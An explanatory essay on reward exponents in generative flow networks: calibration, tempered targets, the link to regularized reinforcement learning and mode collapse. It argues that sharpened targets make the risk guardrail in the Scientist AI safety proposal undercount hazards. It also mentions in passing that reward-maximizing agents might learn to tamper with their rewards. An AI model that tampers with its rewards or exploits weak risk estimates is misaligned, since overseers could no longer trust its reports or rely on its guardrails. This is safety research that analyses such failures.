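# Reward temperature in generative flow networks: calibrated sampling and optimization

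## How a generative flow network samples, and what the reward exponent changes

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model that builds an object in steps, such as a molecule from chemical fragments or a graph from its edges. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score called the reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, with drug discovery in mind. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, and in their setting the best policy for doing so produces the same molecule over and over. A chemist who can test a large batch of candidates would rather have many different good molecules, because the computed score only roughly predicts laboratory results.

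Users of GFlowNets often raise the reward to a power, β, before training. A β above 1 shifts sampling towards the objects with the highest reward, and as β grows the sampler approaches plain maximization. In molecule design, β can be chosen on practical grounds. But when the objects are hypotheses and the reward measures how well each one explains some data, only β = 1 is correct, because it gives the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns.

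Yoshua Bengio's more recent work on AI safety depends on calibrated probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and pursues no goals. Its world model generates theories about the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions and states how uncertain the answers are. Part of the case for its safety is that people could rely on these probabilities. If GFlowNets perform well only at a high reward exponent β, a Scientist AI built on them would have to trade performance against calibration. The question is whether strong performance requires an exponent that gives up the calibrated posterior.

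### One small object, built in steps

Suppose an object is an unordered pair of blocks, each of type A or B. The three finished objects, AA, AB and BB, have rewards of 4, 2 and 1. The online tutorial *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers* works through a network of this shape with the same rewards. The partition function, Z, is the sum of the rewards, 7. A sampler that draws objects in proportion to their rewards should produce AA in 4/7 of its draws, AB in 2/7 and BB in 1/7.

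Construction starts from the empty state and takes two steps, each adding an A or a B. Every partial or finished object is a state, and the forward policy, P_F, gives the probabilities of the next steps from each state. In a real GFlowNet, a neural network computes these probabilities. A complete path from the empty state to a finished object is a trajectory. AA and BB have one trajectory each, but AB has two, since either block may come first.

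The extra path biases simpler methods. A sampler that treats construction as a tree, with a separate leaf for every order of steps, gives each path a probability proportional to the reward at its end, so it counts AB's reward twice. The weights become 4, 4 and 1, and AB is sampled as often as AA despite having half the reward. In the first GFlowNet paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the tree method samples an object x with n(x) construction orders with probability proportional to n(x) × R(x). Larger molecules have many more construction orders than smaller ones, so they dominate the samples, and the bias can grow exponentially with path length.

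GFlowNets avoid the double counting by treating construction as water flowing through pipes. Water enters the empty state at 7 litres a minute, each finished object drains exactly its reward, and no water is gained or lost at the states in between. AB drains 2 litres, which can arrive through A or B. The backward policy, P_B, determines how much comes through each by giving, for any state, the probabilities of the states that could have come just before it. With an even split, AB receives 1 litre from each, so state A carries 5 litres (4 for AA and 1 for AB) and state B carries 2.

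The flow through a state or along a transition is an unnormalized probability. The forward policy gives each transition a probability equal to its flow divided by the flow through the state it leaves. From the empty state, the policy moves to A with probability 5/7 and to B with probability 2/7. From A, it finishes as AA with probability 4/5 and as AB with probability 1/5. From B, it finishes as AB or BB with probability 1/2 each. Multiplying along each path and adding the two paths to AB gives 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/7 for AA, 5/7 × 1/5 + 2/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 for AB, and 2/7 × 1/2 = 1/7 for BB.

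A different split would also have worked. If P_B sends all of AB's flow through A, the flows at A and B become 6 and 1 and the forward probabilities change, but the finished objects are still sampled in the ratio 4:2:1. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) explains that each choice of backward policy determines one correct flow, and therefore one forward policy. Developers can keep P_B fixed, for instance by giving all preceding states equal probability, or train it together with P_F.

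### The balance condition

Nobody can do this bookkeeping by hand for molecules. The drug task in the first GFlowNet paper has up to 10^16 states, which puts Z out of reach, and the number of paths to a single object can be enormous too. Whitammer and colleagues replaced the sums with a condition on one trajectory at a time, which they call trajectory balance. For a path s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ = x it requires

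Z × P_F(s₁|s₀) × … × P_F(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(sₙ₋₁|sₙ) × … × P_B(s₀|s₁)

The left side is the amount of water that the forward policy sends down this path. The right side is the share of x's reward that the backward policy assigns to it. For the path to AB through A in the example, the left side is 7 × 5/7 × 1/5 = 1 and the right side is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.

If the balance condition holds on every path, the network samples each object x with probability proportional to its reward R(x). We can show this by adding up the condition over all the paths that end at x. The left sides add up to Z times P(x), the total probability of building x. The right sides add up to R(x) times the total probability of all backward walks from x to the start, which is 1 because every backward walk reaches the start. So Z × P(x) = R(x), and P(x) = R(x)/Z. Because the probabilities P(x) sum to 1, Z, which is also adjusted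 during training, must equal the sum of the rewards over all objects.

The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the condition's two sides. It is zero when the sides are equal and grows as either exceeds the other. A training run draws paths, usually from the current forward policy or a more random version of it, and adjusts the network and the estimate of Z to reduce the loss. The paths can come from almost any source as long as every path has some chance of appearing. Two older losses, flow matching and detailed balance, apply the same balance requirement at single states or single steps and have the same solution.

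The guarantee holds when the loss is zero on all paths, but a neural network trained on a sample of paths for a large problem normally does not reach zero loss. *Avoid What You Know*, a 2026 paper on exploration, illustrates one failure with a target distribution shaped like rings. A model trained with occasional random steps may draw too often from a region it already fits well and misrepresent other regions of high probability. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) addresses how much a small remaining loss matters by relating the expected size of the balance losses to the mismatch between the sampled distribution and the target.

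### Raising the reward to a power

Nothing in the proof depends on where the positive numbers R(x) come from, so R(x)^β can take the place of R(x) throughout. The target becomes

p(x) = R(x)^β / Z(β), where Z(β) is the sum of R(x)^β over all objects.

This is the tempered distribution, after the "tempered reward" of Kim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*. For the three pairs of blocks it looks like this:

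| β | AA (reward 4) | AB (reward 2) | BB (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| towards infinity | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At β = 0 every reward becomes 1, so all finished objects are equally likely. This differs from building objects at random, where a coin flip at each step produces AB half of the time. At β = 1 each object's probability is proportional to its reward. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the object with the highest reward, or divides evenly among those that tie for it, so sampling becomes maximization. Between these extremes, the odds between two objects equal the ratio of their rewards raised to the power β, so AA is twice as likely as AB at β = 1 and 2⁴ = 16 times as likely at β = 4.

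Designers sharpen the target so that finding high-reward objects takes fewer samples. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, a 2023 paper on ordering the operations of a computer program, first set the reward equal to a schedule's speedup, but finding schedules with a high speedup then took prohibitively many samples. In the first GFlowNet paper, Bengio and colleagues trained one model with the unmodified reward and another with β = 4, and the higher exponent shifted the rewards of the generated molecules upwards, as they expected. Later molecule experiments used larger exponents, with 16 in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) and trials of 32 and 64 in *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025).

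A developer does not have to fix the exponent β before training. Kim and colleagues train a single model over a range of exponents by giving the network β as an extra input and learning Z as a function of β. The user can then set β to sample broadly or to concentrate on high-reward objects.

### What "high temperature" means

The word temperature comes from physics. Write the reward as R(x) = exp(−E(x)), where E is an energy. Then R(x)^β = exp(−βE(x)), which is the Boltzmann distribution with β equal to 1 divided by the temperature. A high β is therefore a low temperature, and it makes the distribution sharp. The first GFlowNet paper keeps to this sense: Bengio and colleagues write that the generator stays around the highest modes at low temperature and explores more at a higher one. (A mode is a distinct high-reward object or a cluster of similar ones.)

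Later papers use "temperature" more loosely. *TacoGFN* (2023), on designing molecules for a given protein pocket, introduces β as an exponent on the reward and then calls it a "reward temperature". The 2025 work on template-based generation does the same for its values of 32 and 64, although in physics an exponent of 64 would correspond to a temperature of 1/64. Kim and colleagues use both conventions within one introduction. They first equate lower temperatures with high β and describe the resulting distributions as extremely selective, but later write that "a higher temperature results in a peakier reward landscape". When someone reports that GFlowNets do best at "high temperatures", they usually mean a high inverse temperature, and so a low temperature. The formula shows which convention is in use. If the number is an exponent on the reward, a larger value gives a sharper distribution.

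"Temperature" can also refer to a separate setting. Many training schemes flatten the forward policy while collecting trajectories by dividing its logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) by a temperature T. *Thompson sampling for improved exploration in GFlowNets* (2023) lists this "tempering" among the standard exploration strategies. It changes which trajectories are used for training, but not the target distribution. Whitammer and colleagues report the two settings separately for their sequence experiments, with a reward exponent of 3 and a sampling temperature of 1.

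A value of β is also hard to interpret, or to compare between papers, without knowing which function of the raw score it acts on. The tutorial with the 4:2:1 example defines the target through exp(R(x)) instead of R(x), so a molecule with reward 4 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one with reward 2, rather than twice as likely. Under that definition, multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as setting β = 10. Under R(x)^β, the same multiplication does not change the distribution, because the constant factor cancels against Z(β).

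### Two kinds of reward

Whether there is a correct β depends on what the reward measures. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the reward is a prior times a likelihood, the trained policy samples from the posterior. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data given that hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. Z is then the total probability of the data, summed over all hypotheses. This sum is usually what makes Bayesian calculation hard, and a GFlowNet learns an estimate of it during training.

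The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) applies this to Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows record how variables depend on one another. The flow network samples candidate graphs, and the samples show which graphs are plausible given the data, and how plausible they are. With β = 1, the target distribution is the posterior. Setting β = 2 would square both the prior and the likelihood, and squaring the likelihood amounts to counting every observation twice.

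When the reward is a score for binding affinity, no observation could show that β = 1 is right and β = 4 wrong. In the first GFlowNet paper, the reward for a molecule is a neural network's estimate of how strongly it binds to an enzyme, soluble epoxide hydrolase. The network was trained on 300,000 molecules scored by docking software, with the scores rescaled so that most fell between 0 and 10. At β = 1, a molecule with a score of 8 is twice as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 4, but that ratio comes from the rescaling and does not correspond to any probability that could be measured. There are good reasons to avoid an extreme β and keep some variety among the samples, since the score is a proxy and the highest-scoring molecule may fail in the laboratory, but those reasons do not determine a specific value.

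A distribution may be called a posterior even when its reward is not a likelihood. In *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation*, Pandey, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) first train a model on easily computed properties such as drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. They then fine-tune a second model to sample in proportion to the first model's probability times a task reward. They call the first distribution a prior and the second a posterior. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the task reward measures the merit of a molecule rather than the probability of any data.

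Some rewards fall in between. In one experiment, Whitammer and colleagues generated short proteins with antimicrobial activity, using as the reward a classifier's estimate of the probability that a sequence has such activity. If we trust the classifier and assume that all sequences are equally likely beforehand, β = 1 gives the posterior distribution of sequences given that they are antimicrobial. The researchers tried exponents of 2, 3 and 4 and used 3, which is reasonable for someone who wants strong candidates and doesn't need the distribution itself.

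### Sampling accuracy and calibration

Sampling accuracy is how closely a trained model's samples follow its target distribution, whatever that distribution is. Calibration is how closely the probabilities assigned to claims match how often those claims are true. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims assigned a probability of 80% should be true.

A GFlowNet can sample its target exactly and still give miscalibrated probabilities. Suppose the three pairs of blocks stand for rival hypotheses, with prior times likelihood in the ratio 4:2:1. Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of 57%, but a perfectly trained GFlowNet at β = 4 draws it 94% of the time. If the prior and the likelihood are sound, the first hypothesis is false in 43% of such cases, while anyone who read the 94% as a probability would expect 6%. The sampler's loss is zero on every path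 and its Z(β) is exact, so the discrepancy comes from the target, which overstates the support for the first hypothesis.

Setting β = 1 removes this fault but not others. A poorly trained model still samples from the wrong distribution, even though its target is correct. A perfectly trained one reproduces any error in the prior or the likelihood, so its probabilities can still be badly off.

Researchers usually test a GFlowNet for accuracy. On small grids, where a computer can add up every reward, they compare the sampled frequencies with the exact target. For larger problems, Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) describe a typical summary metric in *GFlowState*. Researchers take a validation set of objects, estimate the model's probability of building each one, and correlate the log of that probability with the log of the reward. As Whitammer and colleagues observe, a perfect model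 has a correlation of 1 because the two logs differ only by the constant log Z.

The log-probability of a perfect model at β = 4 also has a correlation of 1 with the original log-reward. It equals 4 log R(x) − log Z(4), which is a straight line in log R(x). The exponent sets the slope of this line, which correlation ignores. Researchers can therefore report a near-perfect correlation for a sampler whose output is far too confident when read as the probability of hypotheses.

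## Theory: what raising the exponent does to the distribution

Taking the log of the odds between two objects x and y in the tempered distribution gives

log [p(x) / p(y)] = β × [log R(x) − log R(y)]

because Z(β) cancels. Doubling β doubles every log-odds. The ranking of the objects never changes, and two objects with equal rewards stay equally likely at every β. An exact sampler also loses no information: raising its probabilities to the power 1/β and renormalizing brings back the distribution at β = 1, which is the idea behind attempts to reweight tempered samples.

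Claims do not keep their ranking in this way, because a claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses under which it is true. Suppose a claim is false under one hypothesis with a posterior probability of 40% and true under six others with 10% each, so its probability is 60%. At β = 2 the weights are 0.06 for the claim and 0.16 against it, so its probability falls to 27%, and at β = 4 it falls to about 2%. A reader could not recover the 60% from the 2% alone, because with a single hypothesis on each side, a posterior probability of 28% would also fall to about 2% at β = 4.

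Raising β reliably increases the average log-reward. If Z(β) is the sum of exp(β log R(x)) over all objects, then the first derivative of log Z(β) with respect to β is the mean of log R under the tempered distribution, and the second derivative is the variance of log R. The mean therefore rises with β at a rate equal to the variance, which cannot be negative. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the general form of this standard result for any bounded reward. For the three pairs of blocks with rewards 4, 2 and 1, the mean of log R is 0.99 at β = 1 and the variance is 0.25. At β = 4, the mean is 1.34 and the variance is only 0.03. The mean cannot exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39, so raising β further can increase it very little.

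As β goes to infinity, sampling in proportion to R(x)^β turns into maximization. If we divide every R(x)^β by the highest reward raised to β, the best objects keep a weight of 1, while every other weight is a number below 1 raised to the power β and shrinks to zero. This can be slow when other rewards are close to the highest. At β = 64, an object with 99% of the top reward is still about half as likely as one of the best objects.

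### Why a score needs a high exponent

Suppose a design problem has one million objects with a reward of 0.1 and ten with a reward of 1. The ten good objects have a total weight of 10 at every β, while the million poor ones have a total weight of 1,000,000 × 0.1^β. The good objects receive these shares of the samples:

| β | Share of samples that are good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 9% |
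| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 91% |
| 8 | 99.9% |

At β = 1 the sampler works as intended, since each good object is ten times as likely as each poor one. But the poor objects outnumber the good ones by 100,000 to one, so a chemist who drew 1,000 samples would probably find no good objects. At β = 4, the same number of samples would contain about 90.

The two groups are equally likely to be sampled when the reward ratio raised to β equals the ratio of their numbers, here 10^β = 100,000, or β = 5. The variance of log R is greatest at this point, so the output changes fastest with β there. If the poor objects had a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.1, β would have to be almost 17. A score that gives good and poor molecules similar values can therefore require the exponents of 16 and above used in molecule experiments.

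If the objects were hypotheses and each reward were the prior times the likelihood, 0.01% would be the correct posterior probability, and the 99.9% at β = 8 would be far too high.

A likelihood is a product over observations, so it usually becomes sharp as data accumulate, even with β at 1. Suppose one hypothesis gives each of 100 observations a probability of 0.9, and a rival gives each of them 0.8. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.8)^100, or about 130,000. If all hypotheses had equal prior probability, ten of the first kind would hold 57% of the posterior against a million of the second, and more data would raise that share. A docking score does not accumulate evidence like this, so the designer has to set the sharpness by choosing β.

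### The same target in reinforcement learning

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the expected total reward, or return, plus α times the entropy of the policy's choices, where α is the temperature. The best policy takes each path with probability proportional to exp(return/α). If the return is log R(x) and α = 1/β, this becomes exp(β log R(x)) = R(x)^β, the tempered reward. A larger β therefore gives randomness less weight. At β = 4, a unit of entropy adds as much to the objective as a quarter of a unit of log-reward. As β grows, the entropy term vanishes and ordinary reward maximization remains.

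This formula gives the probabilities of paths rather than of finished objects, so it brings back the double counting that GFlowNets avoid. With the blocks at β = 4, the uncorrected weights of AA, AB and BB are 256, 32 and 1, so AB receives 11% of the samples instead of the correct 6%. Raising β does not remove the bias, because even in the limit, objects that tie for the highest reward would share the probability in proportion to their numbers of paths.

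Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed how to correct the reward so that the optimal reinforcement learning policy is the GFlowNet's forward policy. They add the log of the backward probability P_B to the reward of each construction step. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, generalized the result. At temperature 1/β, the corrected return of a path is

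log R(x) + (1/β) × [sum of log P_B over the steps of the path]

Multiplying by β and exponentiating gives R(x)^β times the product of the backward probabilities. These products sum to 1 over all paths to x, so the total probability of x is proportional to R(x)^β, as required. For AB at β = 4, each of the two paths has weight 16 × 1/2 = 8, which gives the correct total of 16. Without the factor 1/β, each path would have weight 16 × (1/2)⁴ = 1, and the total for AB would be 2 instead of 16.

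When a model writes text from left to right, each partial text has only one predecessor, so every backward probability is 1 and the correction disappears. Results about entropy-regularized training of language models therefore apply to GFlowNets on the same task without adjustment.

The correspondence extends to the training methods. Deleu and colleagues prove that trajectory balance is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, once the reward includes the correction. Tiapkin and colleagues trained GFlowNets with standard entropy-regularized algorithms and found that these could match or outperform the established GFlowNet losses. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) connects trajectory balance to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they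 are equal. When the training paths come from the current forward policy, the gradient of the loss with respect to that policy's parameters is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the policy's distribution over paths to the target's.

At the same exponent, a perfectly trained GFlowNet and a perfectly trained entropy-regularized agent with the corrected reward sample each object with the same probability. The GFlowNet's samples therefore become just as concentrated as the agent's when the target is concentrated.

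### Two places to put the exponent

Developers who fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning usually want to keep it close to the original. They freeze a copy, called the reference model, and maximize

mean score − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The papers on this subject usually write β for the penalty coefficient, which is 1/β in the notation used here. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

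prior × exp(β × score)

where the prior is the answer's probability under the reference model. Dymetman shows that the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the policy to this distribution, so maximizing the objective and matching the distribution are the same task.

In this formula the exponent acts on the score and leaves the prior alone. Raising the whole of a GFlowNet's reward to a power, when that reward is a prior times a likelihood, gives (prior × likelihood)^β instead. The log-odds between two hypotheses show the difference:

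- for (prior × likelihood)^β: β × (difference in log prior) + β × (difference in log likelihood)
- for prior × exp(β × score): (difference in log prior) + β × (difference in score)

If the score is the log-likelihood, both expressions give the exact posterior at β = 1. At β = 2 both count every observation twice, but they treat hypotheses with equal likelihood differently. The second expression preserves the prior odds between such hypotheses at every β, while the first turns prior odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 at β = 2, even though the data support both hypotheses equally.

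### When the limit is itself a posterior

The difference matters most when the score is pass or fail, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 30% to four answers, A, B, C and D. A, B and C pass and score 1, while D fails and scores 0. In the formula that raises everything to a power, the likelihood is also 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

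| Answer | Prior | Prior × exp(score), β = 1 | Prior × exp(5 × score), β = 5 | Prior × exp(β × score), β towards infinity | (Prior × likelihood)^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | 40% | 49.4% | 57.0% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
| B (passes) | 20% | 24.7% | 28.5% | 28.6% | 5.9% |
| C (passes) | 10% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| D (fails) | 30% | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

As β grows under prior × exp(β × score), the probability of D goes to zero while A, B and C stay in the ratio 4:2:1. The limit is the prior conditioned on passing, which is the Bayesian posterior after learning only that the answer passes. The last column also removes D, but it raises the prior to the fourth power, which puts almost all the probability on A. Raising that exponent further would push A's probability toward 1.

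Dymetman proves this limit for any pass/fail score. If the reference model passes a fraction a of the time, the tempered model passes a fraction

a × exp(β) / (1 − a + a × exp(β))

of the time. The remaining failure rate is also the total variation distance from the exact posterior, meaning the largest error in the probability of any event. In the table at β = 5, no event's probability is off by more than 0.3 percentage points. High β therefore does not always destroy a posterior; here a higher β brings the distribution closer to one.

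The exponent needed to reach a given pass rate depends on the model's initial pass rate. To pass 90% of the time, a model that starts at 10% needs β ≈ 4.4, one that starts at 50% needs β ≈ 2.2, and one that starts at 90% needs no change. For this reason, Dymetman considers the target pass rate easier to interpret than the penalty coefficient.

The result has two conditions. First, passing must be conclusive. Suppose a test result is only 20 times as likely if the truth is A, B or C as it is if the truth is D. The correct posterior then multiplies the first three priors by 20, which corresponds to β = log 20 ≈ 3. Any higher exponent overstates the evidence, and the limit excludes D, which the evidence leaves possible. Second, the conclusions must concern only what the checker checks, even if it is perfectly reliable. If a program accepts a proof with the right final answer and faulty reasoning,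 the limit is still the posterior given acceptance, but it does not establish whether the reasoning is sound.

Second, every answer worth keeping must share the top score. With a graded score, the limit is the prior restricted to the answers with the highest score. If one answer scores 0.91 and the next 0.90, the limit gives the second answer zero probability, even if the gap reflects no evidence.

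### Do the usual settings specify a single mode?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual training objective itself causes fine-tuned models to lose variety. They claim that even unlimited compute and perfect optimization would often produce a model with one dominant kind of answer. They support this with two results about the target distribution, prior × exp(β × score).

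One concerns unequal rewards. The authors call a penalty coefficient of 0.001 common, which means β = 1,000. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes exp(100) times as likely, a factor above 10^43. This calculation is sound, and for graded rewards it is a strong reason to expect a single mode, but it depends on the scale of the score. If the rewards differed by 0.001, the factor would be only 2.7, so rescaling a score, or dividing it by the length of the answer, changes the sharpness just as changing β would.

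GX-Chen and colleagues also show that two correct answers with the same reward keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one was a thousand times rarer than the other before training, it stays a thousand times rarer. They count this as a failure too, because they informally define a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward samples have a high probability. This is a shortcoming for a drug designer who wants every good candidate, but it is the correct behaviour for someone who wants a posterior, since a check that both answers pass gives no reason to change the odds between them. Any concentration among equally rewarded answers comes from the prior.

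The paper's remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks one good answer as an anchor and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until the target gives all of them the anchor's probability. In the table above, it would give A, B and C equal shares. The two aims conflict here because the method achieves variety by cancelling the prior, so the result is a posterior only if the prior already treated the good answers as equally likely.

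When both the rewards and the priors differ, the most likely mode depends on β. In an example from the paper, one mode has a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the first is almost seven times as likely under the reference model. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 7.6, and the higher-reward mode is more likely only above that value. With graded rewards, several modes can therefore have substantial probability in the target only over a limited range of exponents.

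Other papers seem to disagree about whether regularization prevents collapse, largely because they use "collapse" to mean different things. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every action nonzero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But an answer with probability 10^−43 still has nonzero probability, and it will almost never be sampled. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the target without an entropy bonus as a single highest-reward trajectory, which is correct unless several trajectories tie for the highest reward. In that case, plain reward maximization gives no reason to choose among them, and the limit of the regularized problem keeps them all.

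The score can also be chosen to produce any target that the reference model covers. If the score of each answer is (1/β) × log(target probability / prior), the exponent cancels and the optimum is exactly the target, however large β is. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this type to recover a mixture of two bell curves with both peaks intact. The penalty therefore does not force a single mode by itself, because the number of modes depends on β, the score and the prior together.

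### When training collapses further than the target

A model can lose diversity in training even when its target distribution is diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output a random choice of 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 otherwise. With ordinary KL regularization, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. This result is better evidence about training than about the target, because equal rewards should in theory leave the odds between 1 and 2 where they began. A run that settles on one number has therefore moved away from its target, unless the original model already produced almost nothing else.

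Dymetman isolates this kind of failure in a problem small enough to compute exactly. The objects are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when it chooses the third. At β = 5 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 10 it put 97% on 000 alone. The exact posterior gives about 49% to the six passing sequences with a different middle token, which the trained model rarely produced.

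The bigram model's limited capacity only partly explains the collapse. Another bigram model came within a total variation distance of about 0.37 of the posterior, while training at high β ended near 0.67. As β rises, small gains in the pass rate outweigh everything else in the objective, and the easiest way for a bigram model to pass reliably is to repeat one sequence. A more capable model that could represent the posterior exactly also collapsed when training began from the reference model at high β. Starting from a solution at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the result depends on how training reaches a high β as well as on the final value.

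Dymetman attributes much of the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual objective averages the mismatch over the model's own samples, so a model that never visits a region is penalized little for missing it. Averaging over posterior samples would penalize the omission heavily, but requires a way to obtain those samples. Trajectory balance has the same KL direction as the usual objective when a GFlowNet trains on its own paths, so it may have the same weakness. It can also learn from paths from other sources, which lets developers bring the missing regions back into training.

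## What the safety argument for Scientist AI needs from the sampler

A Scientist AI samples theories about the world, and a theory's share of the samples is its weight in every later answer. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues want these weights to follow the Bayesian posterior. A theory's prior shrinks exponentially with its length in bits, so a longer theory must explain the data better to have the same weight.

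The inference machine answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can list every theory, so two neural networks approximate this average. One generates theories. The other trains on examples simulated from those theories and learns to output the averaged answer directly. In this approach, called amortized inference, most of the computation happens once, during training, and later answers take little. Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNets as a tool for both networks. They caution that researchers have tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate.

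Scientist AI averages over theories to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and only one predicts that an action will cause harm. The estimated risk should be 50%. A network trained by maximum likelihood or ordinary reinforcement learning can score just as well by putting all its probability on either theory, and if that theory is the one that predicts no harm, the estimated risk is zero. The Bayesian objective trains the generator to cover both theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this contrast to the one between reward maximization and reward matching, which correspond to β → ∞ and β = 1.

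The comparison omits intermediate values of the exponent β, and the example with two equally good theories would not reveal a problem there, because equal weights stay equal at every finite β. The problem appears when the weights differ. If the split is 52% to 48%, the second theory's share drops to about 35% at β = 8.

### A risk estimate at four exponents

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two predict that an action is harmless, and the third predicts harm with certainty. A guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 1%.

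| β | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 (= estimated risk) | Average draws until theory 3 appears | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10 | blocked |
| 2 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% | 46 | blocked |
| 4 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.07% | 1,378 | allowed |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.00006% | 1.7 million | allowed |

The guardrail stops working at β ≈ 2.5, although the evidence is the same in every row.

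Tempering can also raise the estimated risk. If only the leading theory predicted harm, the estimate would rise from 60% to 99.6% at β = 8, and the guardrail would be too cautious. But a guardrail is needed largely for hazards that the leading theory misses, and a high β lowers the estimated risk of those hazards.

A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because a tempered probability alone does not determine the original one. At β = 4, a theory with a posterior of 10% drops to 0.07% in the table, but it would stay at 10% if it had nine rivals with 10% each.

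### More computation and the wrong target

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI becomes more accurate and safer with more computing power. They argue that the training objective has a single best solution, the desired conditional probability, which a GFlowNet reaches when its loss is zero. The inference machine can train on as many simulated examples as the available computing power allows, so they expect computation, rather than data, to limit how closely it approximates that solution. They contrast this with reward-maximizing agents, which may discover how to tamper with their rewards only once they have enough computing power.

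With a tempered target, more computation still brings the network closer to a single solution, but that solution is wrong. At β = 4, more training moves the estimated risk in the example towards 0.07%, and a badly trained network might happen to give a better estimate. The claim that computation improves safety therefore holds only if β = 1 or a later step restores the untempered weights.

Even at β = 1, a real system would only approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues discuss the risk that the generator misses a theory entirely. They compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where you would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding every peak. To reduce the risk, they suggest giving the system all existing human theories, so that it at least considers what scientists have already proposed.

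Limited computing power also distorts the weights. If a theory's consequences take a lot of computation to work out, the network will tend to underestimate how well the theory explains the data. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect chemical theories to outrank quantum physics for large molecules. They regard this as useful because the chemical theories, which need less computation, give better predictions in practice. A theory's weight then depends on the available computing power as well as on the evidence.

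For errors that remain after training, the Scientist AI proposal includes confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and a stricter threshold where the intervals are wide. These intervals measure how far the network is from its target, but they would not detect that the target itself is too sharp. A well-trained network at β = 4 could therefore output a probability of 0.07% with a narrow interval.

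Temperature comes up in a different part of the proposal. When a question is hard, the system could spend extra time looking for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer. Bengio and colleagues note that changing the "temperature" of a GFlowNet's energy function can turn it into an approximate optimizer for such searches. They do not suggest doing this to the posterior over theories. Whether a sharpened search is safe depends on how the system uses the explanations it finds. If the system checks each explanation and weights it by its posterior probability, the search only affects which explanations it considers. If it instead averages over them in the proportions the search produces, the leading explanation gets too much weight, as in the table.

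### A bound based on a cautious theory

A guardrail does not have to average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper limit on the true probability of harm. They imagine a committee in which each member holds a different theory and one unknown member is right. If all the theories are equally plausible, the highest risk that any member predicts is a safe upper limit. When some theories are less plausible than others, the method selects the theory with the largest value of

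posterior probability of the theory × probability of harm under that theory

and uses that theory's predicted risk as the limit. In the three-theory example, the products are 0, 0 and 0.1. The method selects theory 3 and reports a limit of 100%, where averaging gives 10%.

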